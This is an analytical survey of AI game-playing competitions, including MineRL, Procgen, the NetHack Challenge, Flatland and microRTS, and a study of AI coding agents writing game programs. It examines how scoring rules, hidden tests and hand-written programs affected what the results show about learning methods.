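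The third-place team, SneakySquids, started with GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to imitate Minecraft players. The model learned faster and scored higher than similar networks that had not first been trained on text. It is one of the few entries in these competitions that benefited from training in an entirely different domain, but it too was tested only in Minecraft.

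No agent in the research track mined a diamond. Kanervisto and colleagues suspect that 8 million frames may have been too few, and they recommend that other competitions offer an easier track alongside the difficult one. In the same year, MineRL held a sister competition, BASALT, which had no numerical reward. Teams learned the goals from human demonstrations, and people judged how well the agents had achieved them.

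### Diamonds outside the competition

Researchers working on the contest's task outside the competition had mined a few diamonds before 2021. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) describes a method that compares successful human recordings to find events they share, which it uses as subgoals. The method kept to the limit of 8 million frames and mined a diamond in 0.1% of its episodes, without the rewards for intermediate items. A later version of the 2019 winners' method, with no limit on frames, mined a diamond in 0.0667% of episodes, or one in 1,500.

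In 2022 OpenAI presented Video PreTraining (VPT), which learned Minecraft from online videos of people playing and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its agents could make diamond tools. They received only the image on the screen and used a mouse and keyboard, so they had to craft items through the game's menus. Learning from videos could work for other computer programs, but this model had learned from a vast amount of Minecraft video.

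DreamerV3, first described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and published in *Nature* in 2025, addresses the organisers' complaint more directly. Like the hybrid helicopter agent of 2009, it learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. But its model is a neural network rather than a set of equations designed for helicopters, and it used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human recordings.

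Those 150 tasks are much better evidence of generality than MineRL's disguised inputs, because a method tailored to Minecraft's items would have failed on most of them. The designers could still have chosen settings that happen to suit these tasks, so DreamerV3 may do less well on very different ones.

DreamerV3 therefore solved the diamond task in the sense that the organisers cared about, with a general method that also works in other domains. Entrants in the competition's introductory track had obtained diamonds earlier, but through the Minecraft-specific engineering that the research track was meant to prevent. DreamerV3 did not have to meet the research track's limits, however, so its success does not show that anyone could have won under the 2020 rules. The competition helped make the task a common goal, and its recordings and software gave other researchers a way to work on it.

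*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes the next version, Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds from recorded play, without practising in the game. This approach could be useful for robots that would be dangerous or slow to train by trial and error. The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in the same way as VPT, in 60-minute episodes with only the screen, a mouse and a keyboard. They guided it with a fixed sequence of prompts for the tasks leading to a diamond, so the agent learned the individual skills from data but people still supplied their order.

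## Unseen games in the Procgen competition of 2020

The MineRL organisers suggested testing entries outside Minecraft but did not do it themselves. Another NeurIPS competition, the 2020 Procgen contest that AIcrowd ran with OpenAI, came closer to such a test. Each team submitted training code, which the organisers used to train agents from scratch on 16 public video games and four hidden ones. The organisers had made the hidden games for the contest and nobody else had seen them, so these games directly tested for environment overfitting. The 2008 polyathlon had also tested entries on undisclosed tasks.

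### Sixteen games with billions of levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced the 16 public games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, for example, the agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, while StarPilot is a shooting game with a scrolling background. A program builds every level from a seed, which determines the layout, the objects and when enemies appear. Each game has more than four billion (2³²) possible levels, according to *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*, a thread on the competition's forum.

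Cobbe and colleagues wanted to improve on two older benchmarks. In the Atari games that most researchers used, agents repeatedly meet nearly the same states and may memorise what to do. The Sonic benchmark had separate test levels, but so few training levels that agents struggled to generalise and progress was hard to measure.

To find out how many levels an agent needs to generalize, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. The agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In another experiment, the agents played the same levels in the same order in every episode. They became competent on the first several levels of most games, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game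 in general.

In every game, the agent sees a 64 × 64 colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions, so one program can train on any of them. By design, the games also require little memory and no special method of exploration, and success depends mostly on recognising objects and reacting to them. If the hidden games shared this design, testing on them could reveal that a method was fitted to CoinRun or StarPilot, but not that it was fitted to short arcade games in general.

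### Eight million steps and two tracks

Over 500 people in 82 teams took part, according to *NeurIPS reinforcement learning challenge winners announced*, a post by the competition's sponsor, Amazon Science. The submitted code had to train a separate agent for each game, using at most 8 million steps and two hours on one V100 GPU. AIcrowd says the organisers' own PPO makes real progress in 8 million steps but generally does not finish learning.

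Agents in both tracks trained for 8 million steps. In the sample efficiency track they trained on the full range of levels, but in the generalisation track they had only 200 levels per game. If an episode lasts 200 steps, training contains 40,000 episodes. An agent in the sample efficiency track would then play about 40,000 different levels once each, while an agent in the generalisation track would play each of its 200 levels about 200 times. The organisers tested the generalisation agents for 1,000 episodes on levels sampled from the full range, so the chance that they played any of their 200 training levels was about 1 in 21,000.

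The step limit blurred the difference between the tracks. An agent can score badly on new levels because it has memorised the old ones or because it has not yet learned to play. The entrant dipam_chakraborty asked in *Competition metric seems to favor sample efficiency over generalization gap* how the organisers would tell the two causes apart. One of Procgen's creators replied that they couldn't fully separate them, and called the coupling "unfortunate". With unlimited computing power, they would have trained every agent until it stopped improving.

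### What a score of zero means

To combine games with different rewards, the organisers normalised each result as

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R is the agent's average reward per episode and the other two numbers are constants for each game. For R_max they used roughly the highest possible reward. For R_min they used the "blind" return, which is what an agent earns if it trains without seeing the screen. The constants for the hidden games appear in *Round 2 is open for submissions*, another forum thread. In the hidden game called caterpillar, the blind return is 8.25 and the maximum is 24, so an agent that averages 16.1 scores about 0.5.

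Normalisation deals with the problem of scale that Whiteson and colleagues described and, unlike counting wins, keeps the size of each win. However, Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that an agent choosing actions at random usually scored below zero on this scale. In CoinRun, where the scale runs from 5 to 10 points, the agent averaged 3.28, a normalised score of −0.34.

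### The weight of the hidden games

The contest's rules promised that the four hidden games together would count as much as the 16 public ones. The Round 2 leaderboard followed the same principle with six of the public games. For the final ranking, though, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers' account of the results, gives every game the same weight:

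| Score | Each public game | Each hidden game | Hidden games together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 leaderboard | 1/12 (six games) | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Final, as announced | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Final, as reported | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1/5 |

The change could decide who won. Suppose team A tunes its code carefully to the public games and averages 0.80 on them but 0.40 on the hidden ones. Team B's code averages 0.70 and 0.60. With the announced weights, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.65, so B wins. With the reported weights, A wins:

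A: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72

B: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.68

The score on the public games now counted four times as much as the score on the hidden ones. A team that gained 0.1 on the public games by tuning therefore improved overall as long as its score on the hidden games fell by less than 0.4.

One argument for equal weights is that four games are a small sample, and if each counts for an eighth of the total, one unusual game can decide the ranking. An entry that scores 0.4 less than its rival on one hidden game falls 0.05 behind overall with the announced weights, but only 0.02 with equal ones. The organisers could have avoided the choice by ranking the entries separately on the public and the hidden games, which would also have shown directly whether the leading methods were overfitted.

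The results for individual games appeared only as graphs, without numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the ranking on the hidden games matched the ranking on the public ones. The total scores do not show this either, since an entry with a final score of 0.608 may have averaged that on both groups of games, or 0.71 on the public games and 0.20 on the hidden ones.

Teams also had some exposure to the hidden games before the final. One had appeared in Round 1, and all four counted towards the Round 2 leaderboard, where teams could submit repeatedly and keep their best score. Entrants knew the games' names and reward ranges but not how they worked. Unlike the Sonic final, which used new levels, the Procgen final had no new games, so it could not show whether a team had chosen its settings to suit those four.

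The ten public games missing from the Round 2 leaderboard provided some protection against overfitting. Teams could train on them on their own, but not all did. In *Is it a preknowledge that we should select one of existing submissions*, one entrant admitted that their team had not tuned its submissions to those ten games, although it knew they would count in the final. They made up half of the final score.

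### Keeping the best of three trials

The organisers also promised in the rules to train each of the ten finalists' entries three times and average the results, but they kept only the best of the three. One organiser confirmed this on the forum when an entrant, Linasklim, asked how they had calculated the generalisation scores.

Training involves chance, since the network starts from random numbers and the agent explores at random, so the same code produces better and worse agents. If the scores of an entry follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of three has an expected value of

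μ + 3σ / (2√π) ≈ μ + 0.85σ.

Every entry therefore gains, but entries with more variable scores gain more. For example, an entry with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would do better on average than a rival with a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.03, but its expected best score in three trials would be lower, at 0.608 against 0.615.

The effect was probably small because each score was an average over 20 games. If luck changes the result on each game independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.1/√20, or 0.022, and taking the best of three trials raises the expected score by about 0.019. That could reverse the order of two close entries but would not lift a poor one to the top. If the organisers had kept the best trial of each game separately, the gain would have been about 0.085.

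Best-of-three scoring suits users who can train an agent three times, test all three versions and keep the best. For someone who will run a method only once, it overstates the expected performance and hides the risk of a bad result. A team could fail badly in two of its three Procgen trials without losing anything, whereas a single crash in the helicopter contest could cause an entry that was otherwise ahead to lose.

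The announced rule would have needed no extra computing, since the organisers had already paid for the three trials. Training one entry three times on 20 games, at up to two hours per game, takes up to 120 GPU-hours per track.

### Who won

The final scores in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* put the team TRI first on both tracks. Below it, the order differed a great deal between them:

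| Entry | Generalisation | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 1st (0.6083) | 1st (0.7680) |
| MSRL | 2nd | 7th |
| Schapke | 8th | 2nd |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.2002 | 0.3695 |

TRI's lead of about 0.4 over the baseline on each track is far larger than best-of-three scoring could produce. It is also too large to come from the hidden games alone, because they made up only a fifth of the total.

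The order at the top of the generalisation track is less certain. At NeurIPS in December 2020, the organisers named Adrien Gaidon and Blake Wulfe of TRI as winners for sample efficiency, but Dipam Chakraborty and Nhat Quang Tran for generalisation, as Amazon Science reported at the time. The organisers' later account is inconsistent. According to its text, the top two generalisation teams both used phasic policy gradient, which fits the announcement, but its table lists MSRL in second place with PPO. Linasklim had already found the first generalisation scores suspicious because they were very close to the sample efficiency scores, and higher for some teams, although the generalisation task is harder. In the later table, TRI's generalisation score is 0.16 lower than its sample efficiency score, which is more plausible. The organisers may have corrected the scores in between.

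### Phasic policy gradient

Both teams named in the announcement had modified phasic policy gradient (PPG), which was then new. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues designed it, in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, to solve a problem with methods such as PPO. These methods train a policy and a value function, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current state. If one network does both jobs, it can use what it learns about the image for both. In StarPilot, for instance, the positions of enemy ships matter for predicting reward and for choosing where to fly. But training the network for one job can interfere with the other. Separate networks avoid this interference, though they can't share what they learn.

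PPG uses separate networks and alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, it improves the policy much as PPO does and trains the value function in its own network. In the auxiliary phase, it teaches the policy network to predict future reward as well, by minimising

½ E[(V_π(s) − V_target)²] + β E[KL(π_old(·|s), π(·|s))].

V_π(s) is the policy network's prediction for state s, and V_target is an estimate of the reward that followed. KL measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from those before the phase, and β controls the penalty for that change. The policy network thus learns features that help predict reward, while the agent's behaviour stays nearly the same. The value function can also learn more from each batch of data, because training it repeatedly no longer disturbs the policy. This helps when the agent gets only 8 million steps.

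Gaidon and Wulfe added data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, but only in the auxiliary phase. They probably left it out of the policy phase because PPO-style updates compare the probability of an action before and after each change to the network, and altering the image would distort the comparison. They also experimented with the scale and shaping of rewards. Both PPG teams tuned their settings.

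PPG is not specific to any game, but three of its four authors, Karl Cobbe, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman, also helped organise the competition and had co-written the paper that introduced Procgen. Because the algorithm and the benchmark came from the same small group, it is even more desirable to test PPG on other kinds of problem.

### How tuned PPO came second

MSRL placed second for generalisation with plain PPO, regularisation and careful tuning. Regularisation techniques make it harder for a network to memorise its training data. They should help on the generalisation track, where an agent sees each of 200 levels hundreds of times and so has many chances to memorise them. They should help much less when nearly every episode uses a new level, and they can slow learning. MSRL's seventh place for sample efficiency fits this explanation.

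MSRL's method may also have looked especially good because the other finalists' entries weren't prepared for 200 levels. Round 2 measured only sample efficiency, and afterwards teams had to choose one of their existing submissions for the final. The entrant who started the thread on this rule complained that none of their submissions used batch normalisation or data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting, because none had been meant for the generalisation test. The rankings also can't separate the effect of MSRL's regularisation from that of its tuning.

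The two-hour limit may also have affected which methods teams tried. In *Number of environments in round 2*, a forum thread started by the entrant quang_tran, one person wrote that many sample-efficient algorithms need more than two hours to process 8 million steps. Another explained that methods that reuse old data usually learn from many small batches, while methods like PPO can use a few large batches and finish sooner. PPO and PPG were good choices under these limits. With fewer steps and more computing time, a different kind of algorithm might have won.

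### Procgen in recent research

Researchers still use Procgen in 2026, mostly in its original form. AIcrowd had promised to release the four hidden games after the contest, but recent studies describe the benchmark as 16 games. These studies usually test agents on new levels of known games, as the generalisation track did, rather than on unseen games.

Some papers do not test on new levels either. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) compares four methods on all 16 games, with ten runs per method and 25 million steps per run. Its table of final scores comes from the same 200 levels the agents trained on. This is a reasonable way to learn which method learns fastest on varied material, but it gives no evidence about generalisation.

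Keshari trained PPO agents on eight of the games with the competition's budget of 8 million steps and 200 levels, then compared them with random play on the same unseen levels. The agents were clearly better in five games. In Heist, a maze game, they averaged 2.88 points, while random play averaged 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised their scores on the training levels to 6.94 but did not help on new ones. An average over 20 games can easily hide a poor result in one game. However, Keshari's training set-up differed from the competition's, and the winning entries may have done better.

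The rule for choosing an agent's actions also changed the results. A policy gives each action a probability, and an evaluator can either sample an action according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. In FruitBot, always taking the most likely action was better. Of the twelve published Procgen code bases that Keshari examined, eleven test agents on unseen levels, and nine of these do not specify the rule in the code that runs the test. A contest at least applies one rule to everybody, whereas results from separate papers may not be comparable.

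### Whether methods tuned on Procgen work elsewhere

The best direct evidence of transfer comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who ran their Procgen-tuned version of PPO on the Atari games and got competitive results. Transfer from Atari to Procgen was poor. With its default settings, the algorithm Rainbow hardly learned anything on Procgen until they changed how it was trained, and a small network often used for Atari almost completely failed. Varied levels may force designers to find more robust settings. But Procgen deliberately imitates Atari's style, so these results show transfer only between similar benchmarks.

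Recent methods are often tested on both Procgen and Atari. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) uses six Procgen games and nine Atari games, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the 200-level Procgen protocol and a version of Atari that allows very little training. Good results on both benchmarks would make it less likely that a method fits only one of them, but both consist of short video games played from screen images.

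*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes a penalty that pushes neural networks towards simpler functions, and reports better generalisation on four Procgen games. The same penalty raised a language model's scores on three standard tests of English, but by less than the typical variation between runs. On one test, the score rose from 70.28 to 71.12, with a standard deviation of almost 2 points. The researchers started with other kinds of machine learning and added Procgen at the end, so their results do not show that a method developed on Procgen works for language.

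None of this tests the competition's winning entries. TRI's and MSRL's entries could have run on other games with few changes, but there seem to be no published results of anyone trying this. *Building2Building* (2026) proposes a benchmark outside games and robotics, and lists Procgen and MineRL among the main existing ones. It describes as unclear whether a decade of progress on such tasks carries over to other domains.

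## Hand-written programs against learned agents in NetHack, train scheduling and microRTS

The MineRL organisers tried hard to keep hand-written rules out of their research track, but three other competitions let programmers enter them against learned agents. In NetHack and train scheduling, the hand-written programs won by a wide margin. In microRTS, a small strategy game, a learned agent came first in 2023 after its developer had trained it on the maps used for scoring.

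### The NetHack Challenge of 2021

NetHack is a text-based computer game from 1987. To win, a lone character must go down through a dungeon of around 50 levels, find an amulet and then "ascend". The game generates a new dungeon for every attempt, and a character who dies cannot come back. Winning takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and many human players rely on guides written by other players.

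At NeurIPS 2021, teams could train an agent for NetHack or program one by hand. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered. An agent could press any of 113 keys. The organisers rotated the starting character, so an agent had to play strong fighters such as the Valkyrie and weak ones such as the Tourist. There were prizes for the best entry overall, the best with a neural network, the best without one, and the best from an academic laboratory or independent researchers.

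The organisers ranked entries first by number of games won, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. No agent came close to winning a game, so the ranking depended on the median score. Each finalist could make three submissions, and each submission played 4,096 games.

Hand-written programs, which the organisers called symbolic, took the top three places overall. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, which implies a neural median of about 1,800. Both scores are low by human standards. Players consider a score under 2,000 to be a beginner's, and a sample of 20,000 winning games by people averaged 6.98 million.

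The best neural entry, from the team RAPH, was also mostly hand-written. Its neural network was used only when a monster was near, and ordinary code handled eating, exploring and managing items. Team KakaoBrain, which trained its agent entirely by reinforcement learning, finished behind RAPH. It had separate policies for five of the harder roles and trained each for 10 billion steps. The gap between hand-written programs and agents that relied only on learning was therefore more than threefold.

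### How AutoAscend plays

AutoAscend first reads the screen and updates its record of the game. The record covers levels the character has left, including where each staircase leads, what lies on the floor and how old each corpse is. A behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions, then selects one of the program's strategies. Each strategy is a routine of several actions, such as exploring a level, and a more urgent strategy can interrupt it. Combat interrupts exploration if a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat if the character is badly hurt.

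In combat, the program chooses among 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions. It can also wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, which scares off weaker monsters. A formula scores each action, and the program takes the highest-scoring one. Its damage estimates come from NetHack's source code and a wiki written by players.

Three rules for eating made a large difference, especially for characters that fight badly. The character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none and it is hungry, it eats the rations it carries. If it is about to faint, it prays, but no more than once every 500 turns. The program also identifies unknown items from the prices shops offer and solves the block-pushing puzzles on certain levels.

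A learning agent would have to discover the value of prayer from a few rare moments when the character is starving, and the benefit might appear only much later. Hambro and colleagues attribute the result to such difficulties. Programmers could write a strategy directly, while the learning methods of 2021 struggled to find long sequences of useful actions or to connect an action with its delayed effects. There was also no obvious way to give a neural network the advice in the players' wiki.

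AutoAscend's rules about food and shop prices would not help in a different kind of game. A programmer could reuse its general design, with interruptible strategies and a score for each action, but would have to write new strategies and scoring rules.

### Scoring points without trying to win

Both kinds of entry also adapted to the scoring. Once a game's score is safely above the median, more points in that game don't improve the agent's rank, and playing on uses computing time, so some agents quit after reaching a certain score. Quitting ended 34% of AutoAscend's games and 46% of RAPH's. Some agents, apparently including RAPH's, stayed on the first level of the dungeon, where weak characters live longer but often run out of food.

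This was evaluation overfitting by Whiteson and colleagues' definition, because the stated goal was to win the game, which an agent can't do if it stays on the first level. Hambro and colleagues recommend that future contests measure progress through the game, perhaps by counting achievements. The median of 5,300 also doesn't show how widely AutoAscend's scores varied. One in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000.

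Some of the organisers later released recordings of more than 100,000 AutoAscend games in the NetHack Learning Dataset, and researchers have trained neural networks to imitate its play. A network trained this way inherits knowledge that AutoAscend's programmers wrote down, so its score does not measure what an agent can learn from scratch, even if its own code contains no rules about NetHack.

### Train scheduling in Flatland

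In Flatland, a program directs trains across a grid of tracks so that each reaches its station without colliding. Trains break down at random and temporarily block the line. Railway companies face the same problem on a larger scale, and the Swiss, French and German national railways helped run the contest. According to *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning* (2021), the 2020 edition at NeurIPS drew more than 700 participants from 51 countries.

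Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling, has dealt with such problems for decades. According to *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021), other methods are worth trying because modern railways have become so complex that rescheduling their traffic in real time is virtually impossible. Planning methods had dominated the first contest in 2019. For 2020 the organisers added a separate ranking for reinforcement learning and changed the test to an endless series of increasingly large problems, with eight hours to solve as many as possible. They expected large problems to slow the planning methods down.

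The planners won anyway. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning with Soft Deadlines*, compare the best entries of each kind:

| 2020 entry | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best planning program | 362 | 297.507 |
| Best reinforcement learning entry | 336 | 214.150 |

The winning program passed the learned entry's final score within 15 minutes. It used only about 30% of its eight hours for planning and the rest for running the simulator. The largest problem it solved had 3,256 trains.

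The program starts with prioritised planning. It puts the trains in order, finds the quickest route for the first, and then finds each later train the quickest route that avoids the trains already planned. This is fast, but a train late in the order may have to make a long detour. The program therefore selects a small group of trains, such as those that cross at one busy junction, deletes their routes and plans them again. It keeps the new routes if they are better, then repeats this with another group.

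Breakdowns could still ruin a good plan. Suppose train A should pass through a single-track section before train B arrives from the other end. If A breaks down and B enters first, the two may end up facing each other with no way past. The program prevents this by making trains enter each shared piece of track in the planned order, so B waits for A. When waiting would waste too much time, the program replans the affected trains.

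Flatland suits this approach because its rules are public and exact. A planner can calculate where every train will be at every step, except when a train breaks down, and the length of a breakdown is known as soon as it occurs. A programmer can write down the rule that two trains may not occupy the same cell, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to learn by trial and error how trains block one another. The precomputed Mountain Car policy had the same advantage over agents that had to learn.

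The planner is less narrow than that policy. Its programmers supplied knowledge of how to search for routes and very little about any particular map, so it can solve new rail networks. Its methods come from research on finding paths for many agents at once, which also applies to warehouse robots and groups of drones. Hand-written code can therefore be fairly general.

### A wider gap in Flatland 3

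After a relaunch at another conference in 2021, which AIcrowd's *Welcome to Flatland 3! Get started with the challenge here* lists among the earlier editions, Flatland 3 made the task more realistic. Fast and slow trains now shared the tracks, and each had an earliest departure time and an expected arrival time. The test had 150 problems, with 7 to 425 trains each, and a limit of two hours. Each problem earned

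1 − (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_m) / (m T_max),

where m is the number of trains, Dᵢ is the number of time steps by which train i arrives late, and T_max is the number of steps allowed. If half of the trains are on time and the other half are late by a fifth of the time allowed, the score is 0.9.

Chen and colleagues extended the 2020 winning program and won again, scoring 135.47 out of a possible 150. The best reinforcement learning entry scored 27.868, which the winner reached in three minutes. That was 21% of the winning score, down from 72% in 2020. The rules and time limit had also changed, so the drop doesn't mean the learning methods had become worse.

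The winners did adapt their program to the contest. The simulator was so slow that only about seven minutes of the two hours remained for planning, so improving the plan for one problem could leave too little time to attempt another. Chen and colleagues therefore tuned how many times the program revised its plans. When the organisers reran it on a faster computer, it solved all 150 problems and scored 140.99. A railway would choose different settings because it wouldn't have to wait for a simulator, but the tuning had far too small an effect to explain a lead of more than 100 points.

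### The first learned winner in microRTS

MicroRTS is a simplified real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and try to destroy each other on a small grid. Researchers have held competitions in it since 2017, and scripted programs won most of the early ones. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) reported that a learned agent, trained for about 60 hours on one machine, beat every earlier competition program it faced, but only on a single map.

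The 2023 tournament used 12 maps. The organisers published eight in advance and kept the other four hidden until after the contest, but only the published maps decided the winner. Each agent was supposed to choose its actions within a tenth of a second, without a graphics processor.

*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes the winner, RAISocketAI. Goodfriend first trained one network on the five smallest published maps by having it play against itself. It won 91% of its games against a group of scripted programs but only 20% against CoacAI, the 2020 champion. Goodfriend then trained it against CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 champion, until it beat each of them about 90% of the time.

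That network did not carry over well to other maps. On one map of 32 × 32 squares, it won less than 10% of its games. Goodfriend made copies of it, trained each copy on one particular map, and raised the win rate on all three maps treated this way to over 90%. The finished agent contained seven networks and chose among them by looking at the map and the speed of the computer:

| Published map | Network | Win rate in Goodfriend's benchmark | Win rate in the contest |
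|---|---|---|---|
| Four maps up to 16 × 16 | One for all four | 97–100% | 66–100% |
| NoWhereToRun (9 × 8) | Trained further on this map | 98% | 84% |
| DoubleGame (24 × 24) | Trained further on this map | 98% | 80% |
| BWDistantResources (32 × 32) | Two, both trained further on this map | 94% or 61% | 54% |
| BloodBath (64 × 64) | Fallback for large maps | 25% | 34% |

The benchmark had four opponents, including the two champions that RAISocketAI had trained against, while the contest had 16 of varying strength. Some of the contest's computers seem to have run slowly, which made the agent miss turns. On the benchmark's largest map, RAISocketAI beat only the simplest opponent and lost every game to the other three.

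The rise from under 10% to over 90% on one map shows most clearly how much the agent depended on training for the contest's maps. The rules encouraged this, since a team gained nothing by preparing for the hidden maps. RAISocketAI did well on seven of the eight known maps, but Goodfriend reports no results for the hidden ones, so the paper offers no evidence that the agent could play microRTS on a map it had not trained on.

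RAISocketAI's victory over hand-written programs was also only partial. It won 72% of its games, the most of any eligible entry, but two of the six ineligible programs entered by the organisers did better. Mayari, the hand-written champion of 2021, won 82%, and 2L won 76%. RAISocketAI won most of its games against each of them, but they won more consistently against the other entrants.

Goodfriend later trained networks to copy Mayari's play and then improved them by reinforcement learning. This agent had one network for each range of map sizes and none for particular maps, yet it matched RAISocketAI's average of 88% in the benchmark. Training networks for single maps was therefore not necessary to reach that level. But the new agent had trained on the same eight maps and, like the NetHack agents trained on AutoAscend's games, had learned partly from a hand-written program.

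RAISocketAI remained a strong opponent three years later. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, trained an ordinary PPO agent and tested it on one 16 × 16 map. The agent had trained against TMA, the competition's 2024 winner, but not against RAISocketAI. It won all of its 100 games against TMA but only 1% of its games against RAISocketAI. Their own method, in which the agent also learns to follow commands such as which units to build, raised the win rate against RAISocketAI to 34%.

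The comparison favours RAISocketAI in one respect, because it was trained on that map, among others, and won nearly every contest game there in 2023. Leenders and colleagues also trained each of their agents only once. Still, the agent's results varied so much between opponents that beating one champion did not reliably predict its strength against another.

According to the MicroRTS AI Competition, the 2025 event had a classic track and an informal track for newer techniques that need more time or extra software. In 2026, a separate MicroRTS LLM Competition tested language models against six scripted programs.

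### Whether hand-written entries belong in a learning contest

*microPhantom* (2020), a paper about another microRTS program, warns that competitions meant to encourage new techniques can instead produce hard-coded bots tailored to win. On this view, a benchmark for learning fails if the best way to top it is to study the game and hand-code a strategy. AutoAscend's team spent its effort on handling food, shops and wands, which is of little use to researchers who don't work on NetHack. MineRL banned hand-written rules for the same reason.

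The opposite view is that a hand-written program is the baseline a learned agent has to beat. The best Flatland learning entry of 2020 solved 336 problems, which would have looked impressive if a planner had not earned the same score in 15 minutes. Other learned agents can't provide that check, because they may all be weak. In NetHack, the neural entries achieved nearly five times the median score of an earlier learned baseline but were still far behind AutoAscend.

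The choice between these views depends on what the score is for. The railways want trains to arrive on time, so the planner is the better solution, and a learned agent that cannot match it has no practical advantage on this task. In NetHack and microRTS, hardly anyone needs the game played well, and the score is supposed to measure progress in learning. When a hand-written program wins, knowledge of the game is enough for a high score, so a learned agent's high score is also weak evidence of general ability unless the researchers can show they did not build in the same knowledge.

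Ranking learned agents and hand-written programs separately on the same test, as in the NetHack and Flatland competitions, rewards work on learning while still allowing the two to be compared. The separation is hard to enforce, though, as RAPH's first place among the neural entries shows.

A defender of learning could also object that a contest on one game is unfair to general methods. AutoAscend took thousands of lines of code, and a new game would require thousands more, whereas a good learning method could be run again with little extra work. A fair comparison would then count the total effort over many games, which none of these three contests measured.

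### Programs written by AI coding agents

A study from October 2026 comes closer to such a comparison, although it uses AI to write programs instead of training game-playing networks. Each year, Tsinghua University holds a contest in which the organisers invent a new game and contestants write programs to play it. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 12 of these games and 1,920 programs that people had entered, then had AI coding agents write programs for the same games.

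For each game, the coding agent received the rules, the leaderboard and the source code of the program ranked 40th. It could play up to 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and study detailed recordings of them. It could also test its program against the whole collection up to 16 times, and it revised the code after each test. The language model did not change, so everything it learned about the game had to go into the program or the agent's notes.

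In the game Dorado, players mine gold to hire and improve heroes. The model GLM-5.3 began with a program ranked 41st. After studying the program's matches, the model revised it to stop sending several heroes to the same mine, where their yields do not add together, and to track when each mine was open. These changes raised the program to 14th place. Concentrating improvements on two heroes then brought it to third, and with refined counterattacks it finished second.

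Yang and colleagues rated each program on the Elo scale used in chess. A program with rating r should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^((r′ − r)/400))

points per match against an opponent rated r′, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 400 points therefore corresponds to an expected score of about 0.91. The ratings of the human programs were fixed, and a program came first if none of them had a higher rating. The study reports the median of three runs for each model and game:

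| Model | First places in 12 games | Text processed (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 6 | 737 |
| GPT6-sol | 4 | 260 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 901 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 3 | 1,454 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 550 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 866 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1 | 424 |

Opus 5.5 used a different coding tool from the other models, so the table compares tools as well as models. In the six games where no model came first, the best model finish ranged from second in Dorado to 15th in LOTA, a game of heroes fighting along fixed lanes. Giving GLM-5.3 three times as many tests in four of its weaker games improved its rank in two of them, but it did not come first in any.

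Yang and colleagues found that the models generally did worse in games with longer rules. In five of the six games with the shortest rules, at least one model came first, but this happened in only one of the other six. The number of opponents may explain part of this, because first place is harder to reach in a larger field. The six games with longer rules each had at least 170 human-written programs, and the other six had at most 141.

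The larger problem is that the agents developed their programs against the same opponents that determined their final rank. They saw the result against every opponent after each full test, and only their best test counted. A program could therefore rank first by exploiting weaknesses in these particular opponents, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure performance against unseen ones. The human programs were also frozen, so rivals could not respond to a new strategy as they can in a live contest.

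Chance also affected the results. GLM-5.3 earned a Pacman rating of 2,097 in one experiment and 2,704 in another with apparently identical settings, which moved it from fourth place to first. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, sponsored the study, though its model did not rank first overall.

The finished programs look much like hand-written ones. On average, 79% of their decision-making code consists of fixed rules and hand-weighted scoring formulas, like those AutoAscend uses in combat. Each program is as specialised as AutoAscend and would be useless in any of the other 11 games. But the same coding agent wrote programs for all 12, so the method is much more general than the programs it produced.

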